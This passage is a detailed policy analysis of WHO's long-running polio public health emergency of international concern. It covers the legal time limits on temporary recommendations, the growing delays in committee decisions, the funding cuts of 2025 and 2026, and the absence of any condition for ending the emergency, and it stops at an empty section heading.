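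The article also sets an outer limit. Temporary recommendations "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the determination" of the emergency they relate to. Chan made her determination on 5 May 2014, the next Assembly opened two weeks later, and the second met in May 2015. Read literally, the article required the polio recommendations to end about a year after they began, but WHO has kept extending them for more than eleven years.

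When states amended the regulations in 2024, they changed other parts of Article 15 but kept the sentence that sets this limit and applied it to pandemic emergencies as well.

WHO gave no legal argument for continuing in its statements of November 2021, October 2025 or January 2026, but the wording of the decisions suggests one. Each time the Director-General has extended the recommendations, he has also "determined", on a stated date, that the poliovirus situation still constitutes a PHEIC. If each decision is a new determination, the count of Assemblies restarts every time, and the second Assembly is always at least a year away.

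The way the review works gives some support to reading each renewal as a new emergency. The committee looks at new data, hears from governments and applies the full definition of a PHEIC again, as it would for a new event. But this reading makes the two-Assembly limit almost redundant, because the three-month rule already forces a new decision long before two Assemblies have passed. WHO's phrase, that the situation "continues to constitute" a PHEIC, also describes one long emergency better than a series of short ones. The drafters presumably wanted control of a measure that lasted for years to pass from the Director-General, since the regulations provide standing recommendations for continuing risks.

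WHO's better argument is that states have accepted the extensions. In treaty law, the way the parties apply a text over time can count as evidence of what it means. WHO also extended its COVID-19 recommendations until 2023, two years past the Assembly at which they should have ended. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they knew about both the polio and COVID-19 extensions but neither enforced the limit nor removed it, and no Assembly has stopped the practice. A legal challenge is therefore unlikely to succeed, even though the plain wording of the limit supports it.

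### Meeting dates and growing delays

The table lists the reviews for which at least two of the three dates are known. Most of the dates come from WHO's statements. The publication date for March 2024 comes from PAHO's *Polio Bulletin* (2024) and is the latest possible one. The dates for the 46th meeting come from TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British travel health page. "By" marks the day another outlet listed the statement or the date on the file, and a dash marks a missing date.

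| Meeting | Held | Recommendations in force from | Statement published | Days from meeting to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28–29 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | 5 May 2014 | 6 |
| 9th | 12 May 2016 | – | by 26 May 2016 | up to 14 |
| 25th | 23 June 2020 | – | by 6 July 2020 | up to 13 |
| 26th | 14 October 2020 | – | 22 October 2020 | 8 |
| 27th | 1 February 2021 | – | 19 February 2021 | 18 |
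| 29th | 4 August 2021 | – | 20 August 2021 | 16 |
| 30th | 3 November 2021 | 5 November 2021 | 23 November 2021 | 20 |
| 34th | 25 January 2023 | – | 2 February 2023 | 8 |
| 35th | 3 May 2023 | – | 12 May 2023 | 9 |
| 36th | 16 August 2023 | – | by 25 August 2023 | up to 9 |
| 38th | 20 March 2024 | – | by 6 April 2024 | up to 17 |
| 39th | 8 July 2024 | – | 13 August 2024 | 36 |
| 40th | 6 November 2024 | – | by 3 December 2024 | up to 27 |
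| 41st | – | 9 April 2025 | 10 April 2025 | – |
| 42nd | 18 June 2025 | – | by 29 July 2025 | up to 41 |
| 43rd | 1 October 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 41 |
| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 49 |
| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 21 August 2026 (disputed) | 25 August 2026 | 103 |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | – | 13 November 2026 | 44 |

The intervals between meetings have grown. They averaged 94 days from the first meeting to the 25th, 104 days from the 25th to the 36th, and 114 days from the 36th to the 46th. If the committee had met every three months, it would have held its 50th meeting in July 2026. The longest interval in the table is the 139 days between the May and September 2026 meetings.

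Publication has slowed much more. Between October 2020 and August 2023, every statement in the table appeared within three weeks of the meeting. Since July 2024, statements have usually taken four to seven weeks to appear, and the one from the May 2026 meeting took almost 15.

Most of the delay now comes before the Director-General's decision. In November 2021 Tedros decided two days after the committee met, and WHO took another 18 days to publish. After the meetings of October 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, he took 40, 46 and 99 days to decide, and WHO published within four days of each decision. The committee can therefore meet on time and still have no effect for weeks, because the recommendations change only when the Director-General acts.

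WHO has not explained why its decisions have slowed. In January 2026 the committee mentioned funding constraints at WHO, and a shortage of staff could slow the paperwork. The amended regulations may also have added work, but the wait had already reached 36 days in the summer of 2024, more than a year before the amendments took effect.

### The disputed date in 2026

Accounts differ on when the extension that followed the May 2026 meeting began. Daily Pakistan gives 21 August, while the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's status page has "effective May 2026". The August date is more credible because it is exact and falls four days before publication, which fits the pattern of the two previous reviews. The Initiative's page appears to repeat the month of the meeting, as an older version did for March 2024.

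If 21 August is right, the Director-General took more than three months to act on the committee's 14 May recommendation to extend for "a further three months". A three-month extension starting on the day of the meeting would have expired a week before the actual one began.

Because of the wait, the press also reported old figures. According to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* (2026), the committee had heard of 16 new wild cases since January, 14 of them in Afghanistan, and 11 of those 14 children had fallen ill in 2025. That leaves three Afghan cases for 2026, which Daily Pakistan reported in August as the total for the year so far. The figure evidently dates from the May meeting. Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases by early November, so the late August reports were probably far too reassuring.

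### Whether the recommendations ever lapsed

Read literally, the three-month rule means the recommendations have lapsed several times. In the clearest case, Tedros extended them on 10 November 2025, so they expired on 10 February 2026, and the next extension began 19 days later, on 1 March.

Publication dates imply other gaps. Wherever both dates are known, the recommendations took effect on or before the day WHO published the statement, so they expired no later than three months after publication. WHO published its *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) on 22 October 2020, so those recommendations had expired by 22 January 2021. The committee did not meet again until 1 February, according to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Seventh Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021). The same reasoning gives a gap of at least eight days in October 2020.

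The gaps have since grown longer. WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) was out by 3 December 2024, so its measures ended by 3 March 2025, and the next set began on 9 April (WHO, 2025). Only one extension, announced in WHO's *Statement of the 42nd meeting of Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025), fell between 9 April and 10 November 2025. Whenever that extension began, the two three-month periods left at least 32 days uncovered. Including the 81 days between 1 June and 21 August 2026, the recommendations were out of force for at least 169 of the 536 days from 3 March 2025 to 21 August 2026, or nearly a third of the time.

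Even if the Initiative's date for the 2026 extension is correct, there would still have been a last gap, but at a different time. Measures that began in May would have expired by the end of August at the latest, and the committee did not meet again until 30 September.

None of this ended the emergency, because the PHEIC itself does not expire. WHO describes each new set of measures as an extension. Strictly, the Director-General cannot extend recommendations that have already expired, but he can easily fix this by issuing new ones while the PHEIC lasts. For a government, a lapse mainly affects its legal cover, because Article 43 of the regulations requires a state that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly interferes with travel to give WHO its reasons. A Pakistani official who turned back an uncertified traveller in July 2026 was applying a measure that WHO was not, on a strict reading,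 recommending that day. There is no sign that anybody noticed the lapse or that Pakistan stopped checking certificates.

### How the reasons have changed

By its ninth meeting, in May 2016, the committee had reviewed vaccine-derived virus alongside wild virus for three consecutive meetings. Infection Control Today's *IHR Emergency Committee Addresses the International Spread of Poliovirus* (2016) reproduces the committee's argument that outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus reveal weak routine immunization in countries otherwise free of polio, and that the withdrawal of type 2 oral vaccine a few weeks earlier had made any further spread of that type more dangerous. The eradication programme had itself chosen to withdraw the vaccine, so its own decision was part of the reason for extending the emergency.

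Several reasons recur in all four of the statements from June 2020, November 2021, October 2025 and January 2026:

- wild virus could spread from Afghanistan and Pakistan;
- vaccine-derived virus was crossing borders;
- routine immunization was weak in many countries;
- vaccinators could not reach large groups of children;
- intestinal immunity to type 2 was falling, because children born after April 2016 had not received the type 2 oral vaccine.

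Falling immunity is an unusual reason for renewing the emergency because it becomes stronger with every birth, whether or not an outbreak happens that quarter. Removing this reason would require a new vaccination policy or the disappearance of type 2 virus.

The committee added COVID-19 to its list of factors in 2020, still included it in November 2021, and had dropped it by October 2025. In the October 2025 statement, it listed scarce resources as a separate factor, after donors had cut their support. In January 2026 it added "lack of political commitment" to the things that weaken immunization systems, in a passage otherwise almost identical to the one from three months earlier.

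The committee has extended the emergency both when polio was getting worse and when it was getting better. In June 2020 it cited 70 wild cases so far that year, up from 57 in the same period of 2019, and thought that progress had reversed. By November 2021 the world had recorded two wild cases that year, compared with 129 over the same months of 2020. That September, Pakistan had its first month without a positive result among the sewage samples assessed. WHO reported that the committee was "heartened" but still agreed unanimously to extend the emergency for another three months, which it called a critical period.

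That decision looks sound in hindsight, since the wild virus that reached Malawi paralysed a child there later the same month. The figures also left out the many unvaccinated children whom vaccinators could not reach because of insecurity in Afghanistan, a danger the committee named. But a committee that treats rising cases as a growing threat and falling cases as fragile progress will find reasons to renew in almost any data.

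### Arguing that an old emergency is extraordinary

A PHEIC has to be "an extraordinary event", and that is harder to argue each year. The committee under Rees addressed this most fully in June 2020. It acknowledged concerns about the emergency's length but concluded that the situation was "extraordinary", that polio was clearly at growing risk of spreading between countries, and that a coordinated international response was still needed. These three findings follow the three parts of the legal definition in order.

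The committee justified calling the event "extraordinary" by comparing 2020 with earlier years. It judged the risk of wild virus spreading to be the highest since 2014. Vaccine-derived virus, which had seldom crossed borders before, now did so often. WHO listed nine recent routes of spread for type 2 virus in Africa and Asia, several with more than one country of origin. New strains were also emerging in a pattern that experts did not yet fully understand. By this reasoning, a long-running event can still be extraordinary if it has recently become worse.

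The argument was strong in 2020, but the comparison weakens once the new pattern has lasted for years. By November 2021 WHO was describing cross-border spread of vaccine-derived virus as common, with ten importations in one quarter. The committee again acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency had lasted, but this time it answered that "there are still significant risks" and did not call the situation extraordinary. It also did not use the word in its reasoning in October 2025 and January 2026, when it listed factors that increase the risk of international spread and concluded that the PHEIC continued.

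A significant risk that lasts for years could justify standing recommendations, which don't require an emergency. Only a PHEIC requires an extraordinary event. That is the most disputed part of the test, and the recent statements give no argument that polio meets it.

The committee had evidence it could have used to argue for renewal. Wild poliovirus had been found in German sewage, and the committee was concerned about a rise in vaccine-derived poliovirus types 1 and 3 during 2025. It could also have repeated the reasoning of 2014, when each export of the virus was alarming because people feared that eradication would fail when it was nearly complete.

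That older reasoning depends on a target date that has kept moving. In January 2023 the goal was to eradicate wild virus and end type 2 outbreaks by the end of that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023). By July 2024 the committee was working towards certification in 2026 for wild virus and 2028 for type 2 (WHO 2024), and by that November both dates had slipped another year. After three successive sets of dates, the claim that success is near and at risk is less persuasive than it was in 2014, although the danger of losing ground is real.

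### Whether renewal has become automatic

Every review since 2014 has ended in renewal, and WHO has reported no dissent in any of the statements discussed here. Such committees can disagree, as the mpox committee did in July 2022, when Tedros declared an emergency despite the split. The polio committee's unanimity may show that its members find the case easy, or that people who have worked together for years no longer reconsider it. WHO publishes the committee's conclusion and the factors behind it but not the discussion, so outsiders cannot tell which.

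WHO staff appear to copy much of the text from one statement to the next. In October 2025 the strict list was headed "as of data available at WHO HQ on 04 June 2025", yet it included virus found on 24 August. The watch list of January 2026 kept the September date from the previous statement, although Finland, Ghana and Spain were new to it. These are clerical slips, and the entries themselves had been updated. The main requests to states with wild virus also have almost the same wording in January 2026 as in June 2020.

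The committee has nonetheless changed the categories and the criteria. In June 2020 it treated all states with vaccine-derived type 2 virus alike and asked them to encourage travellers to take a dose. By November 2021 it had separated states that had only imported the virus from those where it was spreading, and had dropped the travel request for the first group. It has since renamed the group of recently infected states a watch list and no longer requires a final report from them. Its power to apply stricter tests before calling a country clear covered only the endemic countries in 2020, but by 2025 it also covered countries with long-lasting outbreaks.

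The committee also judges countries individually and has sometimes departed from its own rules. In November 2021 it cleared China about nine months after the last detection there, instead of the usual 13, because it found the Chinese evidence against further transmission convincing. At the same meeting it criticised Senegal for going almost a year without a vaccination response and urged it to declare a national emergency.

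The lists change often. According to TravelHealthPro, 21 countries and territories changed status at the 46th meeting, among them Australia, Libya and Madagascar. Most changes need little deliberation, since a country's status changes when a laboratory finds virus or when the required months have passed. The updates give each renewal a practical use, because clinics rely on the lists to decide which travellers need a vaccine dose.

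The committee therefore still uses its judgement about which countries the measures cover and what to ask of them. There is much less evidence that it seriously considers ending the emergency. Its best opportunity came in November 2021, when wild cases were at their lowest, but it set no figure for the following months that would have led it to advise an end.

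## Political attention and money during the emergency

The committee's renewals keep the emergency formally in force, but its practical value depends on whether governments and donors still respond to it, since one purpose of the 2014 declaration was to get their attention. If its effect has weakened over twelve years, their behaviour should show it.

### What a loss of attention would look like

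Five developments would count as evidence:

- Donors give a shrinking share of what the programme needs.
- Presidents and prime ministers leave polio to junior officials.
- Agencies move experienced staff to other work before the virus has gone.
- The World Health Assembly stops debating polio or acting on it.
- News outlets run fewer stories about the emergency, and people search for it less, even in years with as many outbreaks as before.

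Funding and news coverage may fall for reasons other than the emergency's age. A donor may cut polio because it is cutting all foreign aid, and newspapers may write less about polio because there is less of it. The emergency's age would be a more plausible cause if attention declined gradually over the years and polio lost more than comparable health programmes with no declared emergency. The record is fullest for money, because GPEI publishes what each donor has given.

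### Contributions before and after the declaration

According to GPEI's *Contributions to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 1985-2024* (2025), donors gave $1,100 million in 2013, the year before the emergency was declared, and $957 million in 2014. Contributions averaged $1,072 million a year from 2014 to 2017, then fell every year until 2021, when they were 35% lower than in 2017. By 2024 they had recovered to $1,096 million, almost the same as in 2013, without adjusting for inflation. Totals from before 2013 are not comparable because they include India's spending on its own campaign and all of the American money, including the part that did not pass through WHO or UNICEF.

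The most plausible sign that the declaration raised funding is the $226 million increase in contributions in 2015. Development loans to Pakistan and Nigeria grew by $223 million that year, almost as much as the whole increase, while contributions from the G7 governments and the European Commission fell from $331 million to $266 million. Pakistan's loan covered 2013 to 2015, so it was in place before the declaration in May 2014. Nigeria's loans began in 2015, and the emergency may have encouraged the government to borrow, but the campaign it had been building up since 2012 explains the loans equally well.

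American funding also rose around the time of the emergency declaration, from $151 million in 2013 to $205 million in 2014. But Congress had settled the 2014 budget that January, four months before the declaration. Britain, Canada and Germany had also made large commitments for periods starting in 2013.

Some donors quickly gave extra money for particular outbreaks. Britain added £13.8 million for the Horn of Africa and the Middle East in 2013 and 2014. In 2017 Japan used a humanitarian budget for polio for the first time, giving $33 million after Nigeria found four new wild cases. Governments often fund outbreak responses without a PHEIC, so the status may not have mattered.

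In May 2023 WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office wrote that the status allows for "emergency disbursement of funding", which concerns how fast agencies can release money rather than how much donors give. COVID-19 and mpox had just lost their emergency status, leaving polio as the only PHEIC. The status might have been expected to attract donors that year, but contributions fell from $950 million in 2022 to $906 million in 2023. They rose the next year mainly because the European Commission, which had given nothing in 2023, contributed $173 million. The Commission, the European Investment Bank and the Gates Foundation had agreed to bring forward €500 million of funding for 2024 to 2026.

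The programme has come to depend more on one private donor, the Gates Foundation, which provided about a third of its funding in 2014 and about half in 2024.

### The cuts behind the 2026 budget

In October 2024 the Polio Oversight Board, which brings together the heads of the partner agencies, accepted that eradication would take longer. It raised the budget from $4.8 billion for 2022–2026 to $6.9 billion for 2022–2029, according to GPEI's *Donors & Financing*. Soon afterward, the programme's second-largest donor withdrew.

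In January 2025, the United States froze foreign aid and announced that it would leave WHO. By the end of March, it had terminated or suspended polio funding to WHO from CDC and the US aid agency, USAID. In TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication*, Hamid Jafari, WHO's polio director for the Eastern Mediterranean, estimated that year's loss at $133 million and expected it to affect mainly staff and surveillance. The State Department had also ended UNICEF's polio grant, although GPEI recorded that American money was still reaching UNICEF in April. Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* reports that other governments, including Germany and Britain, also made cuts.

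The shortfall to 2029 stood at about $2.3 billion in Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*, which covers the Assembly of May 2025, and at $1.7 billion by September. That month the board approved $786 million for 2026, which was $323 million, or 29%, less than for 2025. GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025), the minutes of the session, sets out how the board shared out the cut:

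- It kept up the intensity of campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan.
- It reduced outbreak response from $438 million to $300 million, which accounts for more than 40% of the saving.
- It spent less on surveillance and staff.
- It dropped planned vaccination rounds meant to raise immunity before an outbreak begins.

The European Commission's representative warned that cutting surveillance and outbreak response together could mean finding the virus later and paying more to contain it. Wassilak and colleagues describe this happening before, when GPEI reduced its funding to polio-free countries with weak immunization and then had to commit substantial sums again when outbreaks began there.

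Donors pledged $1.9 billion in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, which reduced the funding gap to $440 million. Only about $1.2 billion of that was new. A GPEI spokesperson, quoted in CNN's *$1.9 billion pledged in fight against polio but huge gap remains* (2025), attributed the remaining gap to "tighter aid environments among traditional donors". The individual pledges add up to nearly $2.2 billion because $300 million with which the Gates Foundation will match Rotary's fundraising is listed under both names, as GPEI (2025) explains in its notes to the pledges. When that money is counted once, the foundation accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Germany, the United States, Japan and Luxembourg together pledged $117 million, less than Pakistan's $154 million. Canada, Saudi Arabia and the European Commission had made their commitments earlier.

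The American share was $46 million, compared with about $230 million contributed in 2023, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global leaders pledge $1.9 billion to polio eradication*.

### Whether the status protected the money

Polio had been an emergency for almost eleven years when the American cuts came, and there is no sign that its emergency status protected it. KFF's *Administration Releases Additional Details of Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* lists global immunization, including polio, among the programmes for which the administration wanted to end funding. The others were HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and parasitic diseases, none of which is a PHEIC. Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, is not covered by an emergency declaration either, and it reported a $3 billion funding gap in September 2025. These comparisons suggest a general retreat from aid that included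 polio, rather than donors tiring of polio in particular.

Polio did regain some political support in Washington. The September minutes report that Congress proposed to maintain polio funding and that the State Department made polio one of four priorities in a new global health strategy. The emergency may have helped, but so may Rotary, which has lobbied Congress on polio for decades.

Britain's contribution to polio eradication fell from $93 million in 2020 to $7 million in 2021, when it cut its whole aid budget, and had recovered to only $18 million by 2024. *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026), written for a British charity that supports polio survivors, reports that Britain has now decided to end direct funding altogether. In *The fight against polio is almost won*, the MP Beccy Cooper objected to the withdrawal and noted that polio is the longest-running PHEIC. Supporters can therefore still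 use the emergency status as an argument, but it did not persuade the government, even though British laboratories were finding poliovirus in the country's sewage at the time.

### Cases and target dates

The table shows the money alongside the results. It includes only the wild polio cases that Afghanistan and Pakistan reported to WHO, not those elsewhere, such as in Malawi and Mozambique in 2021 and 2022. Certification is the formal finding that the virus is gone, made some years after the last detection.

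| Year | Wild cases | Contributions ($ million) | Target for wild virus at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 334 | 957 | Certification by 2018 |
| 2015 | 74 | 1,183 | |
| 2016 | 33 | 986 | |
| 2017 | 22 | 1,162 | |
| 2018 | 33 | 865 | |
| 2019 | 176 | 791 | Certification by 2023 |
| 2020 | 140 | 769 | |
| 2021 | 5 | 759 | Last virus in 2023, certification in 2026 |
| 2022 | 22 | 950 | |
| 2023 | 12 | 906 | Last virus in early 2024, certification in 2026 |
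| 2024 | 99 | 1,096 | Certification by the end of 2027 |
| 2025 | 52 | – | Last virus within 12 months of September |
| 2026 | 29 (as reported to the 46th meeting) | – | Certification by the end of 2027 |

The 2026 entry is already out of date, because Afghanistan alone had more cases than that by early November (42). The year's final count is therefore likely to be close to 2025's and may exceed it.

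Each time the programme set a new date for certification, that date was three to five years away. GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2024) shows that in October 2023 the board kept 2026 for certification, although it now expected transmission to stop only in the 2024 low season. The 2027 date is no more realistic. Nigeria's last wild cases were in 2016, and the African region was not certified until 2020. Afghanistan was still reporting wild cases in late 2026, so certifying eradication by the end of 2027 would require far quicker proof than in Africa.

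Missed deadlines can exhaust people's patience whether or not an emergency is in force. Mike McGovern of Rotary, who now chairs the Oversight Board, warned his colleagues in December 2025 that repeated extensions without progress could undermine the programme's credibility, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025).

### Testing the fatigue claim

The case counts do not suggest that the emergency steadily lost force, which should have made results worsen steadily, or at least improve more slowly each year. Cases fell by more than 90% in three years, rose eightfold by 2019, and reached their lowest point in 2021, when the emergency was seven years old. They rose again to 99 in 2024 and halved the year after.

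Case counts leave out silent infections, so a useful second measure is the number of districts in the two countries where laboratories or doctors found wild virus. Wassilak and colleagues count 74 in 2014, 21 in 2022 and 119 in 2024. By that measure 2024 was worse than 2014, although it had less than a third as many cases. Part of the rise comes from wider sampling, since the number of sewage sampling sites grew from 42 to 190 over the period. But the share of Pakistan's samples that tested positive also rose from 3% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, which is too large a jump for the added sites to explain. The number of districts, like the number of cases, fell and then rose, but it reached its low point a year later.

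Events on the ground account for most of the turns:

- From late 2014 Pakistan recruited women whom local families trusted to visit the same homes repeatedly. The scheme grew until the end of 2018 and seems to have reached many more children, but it was expensive, and the programme later cut it back.
- In May 2018 many Afghan provinces banned house-to-house vaccination. From August that year Pakistan went through a series of political transitions, and the managers of its polio programme changed repeatedly.
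- The pandemic stopped campaigns between March and June 2020, but precautions against COVID-19 also reduced contact between people. The low of 2021 followed.
- In 2022 all of Pakistan's 20 cases were in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The programme paid too little attention to its old reservoirs, including Karachi, and the virus returned to them.
- About a million Afghans had to leave Pakistan in late 2023 and early 2024, which moved many families across a border that the virus also crosses.

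Wild polio also tends to rise and fall over two years, so a single good year means little.

Attention did lapse in 2022, but it lapsed because of a good result, which could also have happened in the second year of an emergency. A programme that relaxes after good figures needs to keep vaccinating when cases are low. Fatigue from a long emergency would need a different remedy, such as ending the emergency or replacing it.

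None of this shows what the emergency achieved. It was in force in both countries in every year of the table, so it cannot explain why one year was better than another. It may still have kept the figures lower than they would otherwise have been, but no infected country was outside the emergency for comparison.

### Slower responses to outbreaks

The better evidence for fatigue comes from outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus, where governments have to mount a new campaign each time. Except in Nigeria and Somalia, countries controlled the type 2 outbreaks detected between 2016 and 2018 more effectively than later ones. Wassilak and colleagues describe a "loss of a sense of urgency" since the acute phase of the pandemic, and say that keeping the PHEIC has not made responses faster. Health ministries often respond to outbreaks by saying that other threats come first.

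A shortage of type 2 vaccine explains some of the early delays, but campaigns still start late even though supply is no longer a serious constraint. The effects of the COVID-19 pandemic are harder to separate from those of the emergency's age. The pandemic exhausted health workers, diverted money and spread distrust of vaccines during the emergency's sixth and seventh years, so a decline in urgency after 2020 could be due to the pandemic, the emergency's age or both.

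The comparison between earlier and later outbreaks also depends on the judgement of specialists who have worked on the programme. They complain that countries no longer behave as the emergency status requires. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate how ineffective the emergency has become, since they want governments to "resume an emergency footing".

### Leaders, staff and the Assembly

Political attention to polio in Pakistan has not declined steadily either. The prime minister's personal representative on polio, whom Wassilak and colleagues call influential, held the post in 2018 and returned to it after the 2024 election, when the government also appointed a new coordinator for the national programme. During the six years between, the country went through political turnover and oversight of the programme weakened. The committee reviewed Pakistan throughout those years and extended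 the travel measures each time, but this did not prevent the lapse.

Polio staff cuts began before the funding shortfall of 2025. WHO and UNICEF reduced their polio staff in many countries over the past decade because they were preparing for a world without the disease. WHO's office in Pakistan started reducing its international staff in late 2019, a year in which the country had 147 cases. That left national staff more exposed to senior local officials, some of whom preferred to report progress. When money ran short in 2025, the programme cut field staff in every country it supports. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Global Fight to Keep Polio From Making a Comeback* (2026) reports that the USAID cuts included a UNICEF project that had trained nearly 30,000 polio workers.

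Polio is still on WHO's agenda. In February 2025 the Executive Board, which prepares the work of the World Health Assembly, said that emergency measures were urgently needed to stop both wild and vaccine-derived virus. Such measures had been in place for more than ten years, so the members evidently did not think they were enough. At the Assembly that May, Hanan Balkhy, WHO's regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean, called the situation "a tipping point". A year later ministers and senior officials from six countries in the Horn of Africa and Yemen met beside the Assembly to discuss polio. allAfrica (2026) quotes a WHO regional director there on "competing health emergencies and financial pressures".

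Public attention is harder to judge from individual news stories. Reuters and CNN both covered the programme late in 2025, but both stories were about money. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025), for instance, reported the cut to the 2026 budget. A yearly count of stories and searches would need to separate interest in the emergency from interest in a funding crisis or a new outbreak. The best test would be the weeks around an extension of the emergency in a year with neither.

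### The Independent Monitoring Board

The Independent Monitoring Board, a panel of outside experts chaired by England's former chief medical officer Sir Liam Donaldson, judges GPEI's performance. In September 2025 the board concluded that some forms of polio were "not under control" and called the funding cuts an "existential threat", the Pulitzer Center reports. The board attributed much of the trouble to American policy.

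Its criticism of the programme is more relevant to complacency. Donaldson told the Oversight Board that September that campaigns were still inconsistent, and that the programme often had no "plan B" when progress stalled. In December he said that the programme kept receiving money whatever its results, with little accountability for them. He wanted funding to depend more on performance, without penalising the most dangerous areas. These are the faults of an organisation that has settled into a routine, but any 37-year-old programme could develop them, and Donaldson did not attribute them to the PHEIC.

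The panel also looked at why communities resist. According to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*, Donaldson wanted to counter the perception that eradication is something "the West wants", and proposed making a committee of the region's health ministers responsible for stopping wild virus in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Dawn reported that the Oversight Board had formalised the proposal by adopting its plan for 2026. GPEI records only that the board endorsed the plan and that several people at the meeting had doubts about the proposal. Gillian Harris, from Canada's foreign ministry, argued that donors would lose confidence without global accountability.

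This disagreement matters for the emergency, which is the most global of the instruments involved. If families and officials in the region already see eradication as a foreign project, another declaration from Geneva may strengthen that impression. A regional body might be better able to press a neighbouring country, though it would have less influence over donors.

### A lever in Pakistan, background noise elsewhere

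Pakistan is the strongest example for those who think the emergency puts useful pressure on governments. Its government has to explain its record at almost every review, its citizens need vaccination certificates to travel abroad, and the national press reports each extension as a restriction on the country. This regularly gives the prime minister reason to ask about polio. Pakistan has repeatedly borrowed to pay for its campaigns, and it pledged more in Abu Dhabi than any other government. Its reported cases fell from 74 in 2024 to about 31 in 2025.

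Other explanations are possible. Polio has paralysed children in Pakistan, the country depends on foreign partners who care about the disease, and it started borrowing for the campaign before the declaration. The lapse between 2018 and 2024 suggests that the reviews help a government that already wants to act but do little to move a distracted one.

Other evidence more strongly suggests that the emergency is being ignored. Outbreak countries have been slow to respond, and southern Afghanistan has kept its restrictions through every renewal of the emergency. The Oversight Board met in December 2025, with the Director-General present, to discuss performance, funding and its own future. The minutes contain no reference to the PHEIC, which WHO had extended a month earlier.

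The emergency puts the least pressure on donors because WHO addresses its recommendations to states with the virus and asks nothing of the governments that pay for the campaign. If Pakistan neglects polio, it faces questions from the committee and its travellers face trouble. When Britain stopped paying, it was not disregarding any recommendation and did not have to explain itself to the committee.

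## Why the emergency has not ended, and what could replace it

WHO publishes the conditions a country must meet to leave its lists of infected states, but it has published no conditions for ending the emergency itself.

### How a state leaves the lists

The conditions for a state to leave the recommendations were already in place in 2018, when Infection Control Today's *IHR Emergency Committee Issues Statement on the International Spread of Poliovirus* (2018) reprinted them. If a state's last detection was a paralysed patient, 12 months must pass from the day that person fell ill, plus one month for late laboratory results. If it was in sewage or in a healthy child, the 13 months run from the day the sample was taken. The state then spends another 12 months in a group that WHO used to call "vulnerable", now the watch list. After that the recommendations no longer apply to it, unless the committee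 is concerned about something in its record. By April 2025 the group's name included the time limit, "previously infected by WPV1 or cVDPV within the last 24 months" (WHO, 2025), where WPV1 is wild poliovirus type 1 and cVDPV is circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

Syria came off WHO's polio lists on schedule, during a civil war. Laboratories last found vaccine-derived type 2 virus there on 21 September 2017. WHO still listed Syria as infected in August 2018, but that November, 14 months after the detection, WHO's *Statement of the Nineteenth International Health Regulations (IHR) Emergency Committee* listed it only as vulnerable. Syria is not on any list in WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Third IHR Emergency Committee*, from December 2019.

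Nigeria waited much longer, because the committee can apply stricter tests to endemic countries with gaps in surveillance. Its last wild virus dates from 27 September 2016, so the ordinary 13 months would have ended in October 2017. But vaccinators still could not reach some children in Borno State, where the Boko Haram insurgency continued, and the virus might have been circulating there undetected. Nigeria stayed on the strict list until 2020, when a regional commission accepted its evidence that the wild virus was gone.

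Nigeria's neighbours also had to wait, because WHO tied the status of the countries around Lake Chad to Nigeria's. Chad's last wild case was in June 2012, almost two years before the emergency began, but WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-first IHR Emergency Committee* (2019) still listed the country as vulnerable to wild virus in May 2019.

The written conditions therefore leave room for judgement, but Nigeria knew why it was still on the list and what evidence would get it off.

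### The missing condition for the emergency

The statements of August 2018, May 2019, December 2019 and June 2020 set out the conditions for states at length, but none contains a condition for ending the PHEIC. The regulations supply only a procedure. After hearing the committee and consulting the affected states, the Director-General ends an emergency when he judges that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state may also propose ending it and argue its case before the committee. The statements from 2018 and 2019 record no state doing so.

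The committee came closest to stating a condition for ending the emergency in November 2018, when it wrote that in an eradication programme "it is the mere existence of the virus in a country" that makes emergency measures necessary, in addition to the number of cases. Taken literally, this means that the emergency lasts until no country is infected. Because the emergency also covers vaccine-derived virus, it could outlast wild polio by years.

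According to WHO's statement on the May 2026 meeting, the eradication programme aims to interrupt endemic wild transmission that year and stop type 2 outbreaks by 2028, with certification to follow. The committee reviews the data "in the context of" these targets but does not promise to advise ending the emergency when the programme meets them.

Nobody has said how low the risk must be for the emergency to end. This matters to governments because none of them can end it alone. Pakistan could eliminate polio within its borders and the emergency could still continue. It also matters to the committee, because without a threshold any remaining risk is enough to justify another three months.

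Setting conditions in advance would also affect how people interpret the end of the emergency. If WHO had announced years ahead that the emergency would end once certain conditions were met, closing it would be good news. Closing it without warning could look like a loss of interest, which the committee says it fears.

A good condition for ending the emergency would be hard to write. Suppose WHO had decided in 2014 to end it after three years without wild virus spreading beyond Afghanistan and Pakistan. That condition would have been met by August 2018, when the committee noted that four years had passed without such spread. But vaccinators then couldn't reach nearly a million Afghan children, and by the following May wild virus closely related to strains from Karachi had been found in sewage in Iran. A condition based only on international spread would have ended the emergency just before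 the virus spread again, while one that also counted missed children would have kept it going.

### What the committee has said about its length

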